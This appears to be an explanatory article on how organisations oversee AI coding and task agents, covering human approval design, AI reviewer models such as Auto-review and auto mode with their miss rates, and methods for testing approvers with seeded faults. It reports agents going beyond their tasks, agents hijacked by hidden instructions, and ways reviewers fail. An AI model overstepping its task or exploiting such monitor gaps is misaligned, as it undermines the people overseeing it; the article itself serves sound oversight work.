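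It also matters whether people answer for the result (outcome accountability) or for how they reached the decision (process accountability). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, reviews experiments that mostly favour process accountability, but it also points out gaps in that research. Many of the experiments used short, stable tasks for which the researchers already knew the best method. Where conditions keep changing, people who answer only for following a procedure may keep to it after it has stopped working. Because accountability helps only under some conditions, a chapter in the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) recommends phased field trials before anyone relies on it to improve intelligence analysts' work.

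Outcomes are a particularly poor guide to how carefully someone checks approvals, because faults are rare. Suppose 2% of proposals are faulty and the head approves 20 a month without reading any of them. She has a two in three chance of approving no faulty ones in a given month. If she were accountable only for outcomes, she would conclude that her method works, whereas accountability for the process would require her to explain how she had checked any of the 20.

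Someone has to question approvers about their decisions. A junior approver's manager can do this, but a senior approver may have no one above her who understands databases, and the people who do understand them may report to her. A second-year engineer is badly placed to tell her that she missed something. A colleague of equal rank from another team could review her decisions, as could an internal auditor with technical help. Reviewing ten decisions a month, at 15 minutes each, would take two and a half hours.

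The reviewer should choose the decisions at random. If the retailer reviews only decisions that caused complaints, it will mostly see refusals, because a blocked team complains at once while a bad approval may stay hidden. The head would then learn that she gets questioned for refusing but not for approving. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes well-designed oversight as including review of both agreements and disagreements with the system.

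### Written reasons and specific checks

A system can also require the approver to do something before the approve button works. Designers call such requirements cognitive forcing functions, and *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) describes them as deliberate friction that makes people engage more critically with what an AI produces. The approver might have to wait for the AI's suggestion, or answer a question before seeing it. In the best-known experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that such designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. But participants rated the most effective designs lowest, so an organisation should expect complaints about them, and senior staff are better placed to get themselves exempted.

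Telling people to be careful does much less. In Skitka's two-person study, some participants learned during training that they could check the aid's instructions against their gauges, which were always right, and others learned that they must. A third group also heard that people tend to rely too much on such aids, and what kinds of error result. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

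| Training | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| "You can verify" | 3.84 |
| "You must verify" | 3.31 |
| "You must verify", with an explanation of the usual errors | 2.59 |

Only the explanation made a significant difference. The word "Verify" had no measurable effect, and none of the three kinds of training helped people notice problems that the aid failed to report. A "Please review carefully" line at the top of the approval screen would probably do as little. Spending an hour showing approvers some of the agent's past mistakes looks more useful, though even the best-trained group followed more than two wrong instructions in six.

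"Verify" may have failed because people could ignore it without consequence. A required written reason is harder to ignore, but approvers can paste the same one each time. A specific question makes that harder. Whoever approves the retailer's database deletion should know when the backup ran and how many orders have arrived since, so the system could require her to enter both. No experiment has tested such questions on agents' proposals. They would be useless if the agent filled in the answers or displayed them beside the box, because the approver could then respond without checking.

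The question should be about something approvers tend to skip. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers rely on passing tests and treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do. Asking them to confirm that they have read the plan or that the tests passed would reinforce these shortcuts. A better question would be what the command will delete that the plan doesn't mention. Senior approvers who rarely see the details need such questions most, and an approver who finds the answer in seconds loses little time entering it.

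If the question takes a minute each time, asking it about all 40 of a day's requests takes 40 minutes, more than the half hour the head has to review them. Asking it about the five most serious takes five minutes. Approving a request on the form should also take as much effort as refusing it.

### Letting a model decide the routine cases

Several agent systems now save approvers time by having a second model decide most requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, Auto-review, which works with its coding agent Codex. Codex acts freely inside a sandbox. When it tries to act outside the sandbox, a separate agent approves or denies the action based on what the user asked for, the organisation's security policy and the likely effect. After a denial, Codex receives the reason and can look for a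 safer way.

In an example from OpenAI's use, Codex took 10,000 actions, of which 720 would have interrupted a user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of these and denied seven. Codex then found a safer way in four of the denied cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. On artificial test cases, Auto-review denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent went dangerously beyond its task, and 99.3% of those in which hidden instructions had hijacked the agent into running code or sending out data. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review offers no guarantee and does not review what an agent does inside the sandbox.

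Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code has a similar reviewer that works in two stages. A quick first check errs towards blocking and stops 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second check reviews the actions the first one stopped, which cuts the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%. But the second check also lets more dangerous actions through. In 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the first check alone missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate for the full process could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had consented to.

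Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve. When Anthropic added the explanations and the results of earlier commands, the reviewer did worse. People might also judge some proposals better if they read the command before the agent's explanation. However, the log of earlier steps did help the volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

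A model that misses 17% of dangerous actions may still do better than a hurried person. In Anthropic's test with hired testers, 86% approved a dangerous command, though the commands differed from the 52 cases and the testers had little at stake. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review where mistakes in important systems would do serious damage. The retailer could let a model handle requests to install software but send every deletion of a live database to a person.

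### What remains for the person

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three arrangements. The 113 participants, who did not work in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for its tasks. The other seven, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet, went beyond them. One group decided whether to allow each action. A second group decided only on actions that a model referred to them. Members of the third group first wrote rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

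| | Person decides every action | Model reviews first | Rules written beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests shown to each person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unwanted actions approved when shown | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. This sent most decisions back to them, and they approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they saw. The difference from the group that decided everything was statistically reliable, but the difference from the model-review group was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Many participants could have done better with a stricter rule. Both actions that read private data were unwanted, so "never" would have stopped them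 without blocking any wanted action, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask".

Some of the unwanted actions were mild, such as buying travel insurance for $12, and nobody had real money at stake. The results also come from people without technical experience, not senior engineers. But they suggest how senior staff could use their authority. If the head of engineering sets a rule that no agent may delete an orders database until a new copy matches it, she decides once, with time to think. If the rule only says to ask her, she has to decide whenever a request arrives, even during dinner. She also has to keep her rules narrow. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had written permissions broad enough to cover almost any program in a common language.

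The model in Yan's study referred all seven unwanted actions to the participants, so those that went ahead in that group did so because a person approved them. A reviewing model can therefore refer every unwanted action and still give weak protection if a careless approver can overrule it. Suppose an agent makes 20 faulty requests. A hurried approver who catches 30% of them lets 14 through, while a model that catches 83% lets through three or four. But if the model refers the faults it catches to a person who approves 46% of them, about 11 get through in all. These rates come from very different tasks, so the total is only an illustration.

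Auto-review and auto mode largely avoid this problem by sending a denial back to the agent. In auto mode, a person steps in only after three denials in a row or 20 in one session. By then the agent is stuck and the work is late, so the approver is under pressure to approve the action without enough scrutiny. Her screen should show what the model denied and why, and she should have to give a reason for overruling it.

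Sending an approver fewer requests leaves more time for each one and reduces the repetition that tends to make approving a habit. But people are more likely to miss things they seldom find. Cymek calls this the low-prevalence effect, and notes that airports counter it by adding images of fake weapons to luggage scans. If a model refers only suspicious requests, faults will be common among them and the effect should be weak. Even so, Yan's participants approved a slightly larger share of the unwanted actions when they saw seven among 10 requests than when they saw seven among 18.

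The effect is more likely to matter for actions that always go to a person. If the database team's leader reviews one deletion a week and 2% are faulty, she will see a faulty one about once a year. She will also see too little of the agent's work to learn its usual mistakes. Reading the model's denials once a month would keep her familiar with those mistakes and take perhaps an hour.

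## Testing whether your senior approvers check less

An organisation can test its approvers by giving senior and junior staff comparable proposals, some with planted faults, and counting how many faults each group catches. No organisation is known to have published this comparison for agents' proposals. But crime laboratories and airports have used planted tests for years, as have companies that send staff fake phishing emails, and their experience shows what tends to go wrong.

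### Stating the comparison

The organisation should write down its question before it collects any data. The retailer might ask, "When senior and junior approvers get the same kinds of proposals, do the seniors catch a smaller share of seeded faults?" It should also decide who counts as senior, how many faults to seed, and how large a gap would justify a change. Otherwise it can keep splitting the results by team, time of day and type of action until a difference appears. With 20 unrelated comparisons and no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level.

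The retailer also has to define a catch, because some responses neither approve nor refuse an action. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes mock cases that the Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, gave its firearms examiners. The examiners never declared a false match or wrongly ruled out a true one, but they answered "inconclusive" in 40.3% of comparisons that had a definite answer. An approver who returns the database deletion with the comment "Are you sure?" has similarly avoided a definite answer. The retailer could count a question as a catch only if it points to the fault, for example by asking about orders placed since the backup.

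For every decision, the organisation should record the following.

| Record | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Rank | Job grade on the day of the decision |
| Experience | Years of work in the field |
| Familiarity | How many of this agent's proposals the approver has already reviewed |
| Workload | Proposals received that day and minutes free to review them |
| Type of action | What it affects and whether anyone can undo it |
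| Time spent | From opening the proposal to deciding |

Senior and junior approvers will differ in experience and in other ways besides rank, so a gap in their catch rates may not come from rank. The most useful people to compare are those whose rank and experience don't match, such as an engineer who has worked for 20 years without becoming a manager. If rank and experience always go together in a company, no calculation can separate their effects.

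### Why existing logs mislead

Suppose the head of engineering and the second-year engineer are equally good approvers. Each catches half of all faulty proposals and refuses 5% of sound ones. The head of engineering's team screens proposals before they reach her, so only 1% of those she sees are faulty, compared with 10% of those the second-year engineer sees. She will approve about 94.5% of her proposals and he will approve 90.5% of his, so she will look less careful in the log.

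Logs can mislead in the other direction too. If the retailer sends her only the proposals that puzzled everyone else, their faults will be harder to find than the faults in the proposals he reviews. She may miss more faults than he does even if she is the better reviewer.

Companies that test staff with fake phishing emails have a similar problem. According to *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), their records mix people who are always easy to fool with people whose behaviour has changed. Earlier results also influence who gets training, which makes it hard to tell whether the training works. A retailer would create the same confusion by assigning its most careful senior approver to its most troublesome agent, because more faults might get past her than past anyone else.

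Hsu and colleagues list the evidence a financial firm could use to show that approval of an agent's actions is effective: how long approvers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, whether the screen shows what an action will affect and its consequences, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. They add a test in which the firm inserts harmless but materially incorrect proposals and blocks them before they take effect. Approval times, edits and rejections come from the log and share its weaknesses. Showing the right information on the screen is necessary for good review but doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the action well. Only the sampled reviews and the inserted proposals involve someone who knows the right answer.

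### Assigning proposals at random

During the test, a computer should randomly assign each proposal to a senior or junior approver, randomizing separately within each type of action. The test should include only actions that both ranks are allowed to approve and are used to seeing. If a junior approver has never been asked to approve deleting a live database, the first such request will look like a test.

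Seeded faults need the same treatment because some are much harder to spot than others. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation over eight months. The share of people who fell for an email ranged from 1.8% for one about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about vacation policy, according to Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short*. The slides in Black Hat's *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting* include the line "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!" If the seniors' faults were as hard to spot as the vacation email and the juniors' faults were as easy as the password email, the retailer would find a large gap that wasn't caused by rank.

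Faults that everyone catches, or that nobody does, are no use for comparing people, so the retailer can grade its test faults by difficulty by trying them on a few engineers outside the test. The US standards agency, NIST (2023), publishes a Phish Scale that rates how hard a simulated phishing email is to detect. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts in the Houston laboratory's wider programme, which covers drugs, fingerprints and other evidence as well as firearms, completed all 901 mock cases satisfactorily. That result is reassuring about the laboratory but cannot show which analysts are better.

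Half of the faults should be mechanical and half conceptual. If an agent proposes refunding 300 failed orders, a mechanical fault might be that the attached list has 330 orders on it. A conceptual fault might be that the list has 300 orders, but the agent treated every order without a delivery scan as failed, although orders that customers collect from a shop never have one.

Random assignment makes the proposals comparable but not the people, so the organisation still needs its records of experience and familiarity.

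### Faults that cannot take effect

A seeded proposal must do no harm even if the approver approves it. The safest way to ensure this is to give the underlying command no permission to change live systems, while the approval screen still looks normal and records the decision. As a second safeguard, the program that carries out approved actions can keep a list of test proposals and block them. The retailer should test both safeguards with a harmless command before it seeds a deletion.

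A seeded proposal can cause harm even when its action is blocked. An approver who believes the database is repaired may tell the shop to reopen, and one who spots the fault may shut down the agent or wake a colleague. Seeded proposals should therefore concern tasks nobody is waiting for, and someone who knows about the tests should be on call. Approvers should learn the result at the end of the day, because telling them at once would put them on guard for the next proposal.

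At the Houston laboratory, the mock cases come from a quality division that is separate from the sections it tests and reports directly to executive management. The retailer could give this job to an internal auditor, with help from a database specialist who does not work for the head of engineering. The police officers whose names appear on Houston's mock requests know about them, so they will not reveal the test if an analyst calls. A colleague whose name appears on a seeded proposal also needs to know beforehand.

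The people who make the tests also make mistakes. In one Houston case, they accidentally contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs. Two specialists should therefore check every seeded proposal, and someone should re-examine any supposedly sound proposal that an approver refuses. Otherwise, the retailer would count some correct refusals as needless.

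### Frequency and the risk of detection

Houston aims for mock cases to make up 5% of its monthly work. At that rate, an approver who handles 20 proposals a day would see ten seeded faults in two working weeks. At 1%, which may be closer to a reliable agent's real fault rate, seeing ten would take ten weeks. Frequent faults give quicker results but keep approvers more alert than they would normally be. The retailer should use the same rate for both ranks.

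Approvers will recognise some of the tests. Houston's analysts identified 51 of the 901 mock cases as tests, including 31 of 284 in the drug section. They noticed handwriting too neat for a police officer, kits with consecutive case numbers, and a crowbar with fingerprints where nobody would hold one. Two analysts who worked near each other realised that they had the same sample, so supervisors began assigning such cases to people who sat apart. Approvers could spot a seeded proposal by an unusual writing style or a customer who appears in no other record. If a senior and a junior approver receive proposals with the same fault, the names and numbers should differ in case they discuss them.

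*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a year-long phishing study, sent its tests at random times in the month to keep them unpredictable. It never sent anyone the same template twice and targeted each person at most ten times.

Houston also gives a Starbucks gift card to analysts who correctly identify a mock case and explain how they did it, and charges them $1 for a wrong guess. The explanations helped the quality staff make better mock cases, but the reward also made analysts hyperaware of the programme. The retailer could let approvers report a suspected test only after they have made their decision, and then calculate catch rates with and without the tests they recognised. These steps matter most if one rank is better at recognising tests, as senior engineers who know the systems well might be.

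Unrealistic tests can also make approvers look better than they are. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before returning to work if they miss too many of the weapon images added to their luggage scans. In Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger's *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners judged 34% of such images unrealistic, often because the weapon lay where no terrorist would hide it. Screeners at their airport caught 88% of the added threats, which probably overstates how many real ones they would catch. The researchers still consider the tests suitable for comparing screeners, because people who do well on them also do well on a certification test. The retailer can likewise trust the gap between ranks more than either rank's catch rate.

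Hsu and colleagues list it as an open question whether such tests predict how approvers respond to unusual cases in real operations. The retailer could investigate by having experts re-examine a random sample of ordinary approvals, but this would be slow. If 2% of proposals are faulty and approvers catch half of the faulty ones, 100 approvals will contain about one missed fault.

### Consent and disclosure

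Approvers should know that tests will happen, roughly how often, who will see the results and what the organisation will do with them. They don't need to know which proposals are tests. Houston works this way, and its analysts still failed to recognise about 94% of the mock cases as tests.

In 2020, University of Minnesota researchers tested the people who maintain the Linux operating system without their consent, by sending them deliberately faulty code changes. Reviewers stopped the changes. The university's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) apologised for the extra work, called the project "ill-conceived" and said one of the four changes was valid after all. According to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), Linux developers then had to re-examine the university's earlier contributions, and their advisory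 board proposed a guide to good practice for researchers. An employer has more right than outside researchers to test its own staff, but it depends just as much on their cooperation.

Results should not affect pay or discipline. Hsu and colleagues say such tests require labour protections and safeguards against punitive use. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests that a missed fault should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. It also warns that monitoring approvers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once people work towards it. An approver who fears a bad score may refuse more actions, so the organisation should also track false-refusal rates.

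An individual approver's result is also too uncertain to justify punishing them. Someone who catches five of ten faults could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

### How many faults and how many approvers

The number of faults depends on the smallest gap worth finding. Suppose the retailer wants to tell a catch rate of 60% from one of 45%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a gap that does not exist and wants an 80% chance (known as power) of finding one that does. If every decision is independent, the number of seeded proposals needed in each group is

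n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power.

Some people catch more faults than others, so one person's decisions are not independent, and ten decisions by one approver provide less information about the effect of rank than one decision each by ten approvers. If each approver gets m seeded faults and the correlation between one person's decisions is r, the retailer has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1) × r. With ten faults each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so each group needs about 323 seeded proposals, which requires 33 approvers.

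The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. At 0.2, each group would need 48 approvers, so it is worth estimating the correlation in a small trial first. The retailer would also need more data to compare the ranks on each type of fault. With 33 approvers per group and five faults of each type per person, the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 18 percentage points or more on either type alone.

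### A firm with eight senior approvers

A firm with only eight senior approvers cannot make up for their small number by testing each of them more. If each approver were tested on 50 faults, their 400 decisions would be worth only about 68 independent ones. Under the same assumptions, adding more faults per approver could never raise the equivalent number of independent decisions above 80, well short of 170.

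Testing a small group can reveal little, as the Houston firearms programme shows. Neuman and colleagues found that examiners' experience, which ranged from 5.5 to 23 years, made no significant difference to the results. But the programme had only 11 examiners and 51 cases in five and a half years. Two examiners also had to agree on every conclusion, which would hide many differences between individuals. A firm that tests approvers who work in pairs should record each person's decision before they confer.

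The firm can instead compare each of the eight approvers with herself when she has different amounts of time, as in the patent research. Each approver might have 15 minutes a day for 20 proposals in some weeks and an hour a day in others, with half of them starting on the short weeks. Detecting a drop from 60% to 45% in the share of seeded faults caught would take about 20 faults per person under each time limit, if extra time helps everyone about equally. At one seeded fault a day, the test would last eight weeks. It would not show the effect of rank, but it would show whether these approvers catch more faults when the firm gives them more time.

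Dissanayake and colleagues also gave each participant a mix of correct work, hidden faults and visible failures from the agent, so that they could compare how the same person responded to each. Participants who missed the hidden faults were often very confident, and many participants ran general checks that could not have revealed those faults. The firm should therefore record what approvers open and check, as well as ask how sure they are.

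Comparing approvers before and after promotion comes closer to measuring the effect of rank, but the comparison has to allow for changes that would have happened anyway. The GitHub reviewers whom Yu and colleagues studied, for example, became more approving as they reviewed more of the agents' code. The firm should test newly promoted approvers alongside colleagues who have used the agent as much but stayed at the same grade. If the promoted group's catch rate falls by 12 points and the other group's by 8, promotion accounts for at most 4 points. It could account for less, because people may win promotion after an unusually good year, and some decline would then follow even if rank had no effect. A firm that promotes two people a year would need many years of data.

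The firm may only need to measure how well the eight approvers check, without comparing them with anyone. If each approver reviewed 20 seeded faults, the firm could estimate their average catch rate to within about 15 percentage points. If that average were 25%, the approvals would give too little protection, regardless of how junior approvers would have done.

### Reading four possible results

The table shows what each result most likely means when both ranks received comparable proposals.

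| Senior approvers' result | Most likely meaning | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lower catch rate, less time per proposal | Too many proposals, or hurried review | Send them fewer proposals or protect time for review |
| Lower catch rate, equal time | They look in the wrong place or dismiss what they find | Ask a specific question on the screen and show them the agent's past mistakes |
| Equal catch rate, higher approval rate | They refuse fewer sound proposals | None for the seniors; help the juniors recognise sound proposals |
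| Lower catch rate on one type of fault only | They check for different things | Add an automatic check or pair them with a junior approver |

Senior approvers who spend less time on each request and have a lower catch rate may not be short of time. The head of engineering may have 40 requests and half an hour, or she may have a free afternoon and still decide in 20 seconds. You can tell which from the workload record. If she had time and didn't use it, giving her more probably won't help, and she may need to explain a random sample of her decisions to a colleague.

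When seniors spend as long as juniors but catch fewer faults, the organisation should show them a few of the faults they missed and ask what they looked at. If the head never noticed when the backup was made, the screen can require her to enter the time. If she noticed but assumed that backups still run every hour, her knowledge is out of date, and the database team's leader may be a better approver. Seniors catching fewer faults in the same time would best fit the theory that power reduces scrutiny, but only if the two groups also have similar experience and familiarity with the agent.

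If seniors approve more proposals than juniors but catch the same share of faulty ones, that is a good result, because they are refusing fewer sound proposals. Suppose 5% of proposals are faulty and both ranks catch half of them. Seniors who refuse 2% of sound proposals will approve 95.6% of everything, while juniors who refuse 10% will approve 88%. The same share of faulty proposals gets through, and the seniors cause fewer delays. However, the lack of a statistically significant difference isn't enough to show that the catch rates are equal, because even with 33 approvers in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 percentage points in either direction.

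If seniors miss more mechanical faults but catch as many conceptual ones, a program that compares a proposal's names and numbers with the log's could find many of the faults they miss. If they do worse only on conceptual faults, such a program is less likely to help. The retailer could then have seniors do some of the work themselves again, or have someone who still does that work review the proposals instead.
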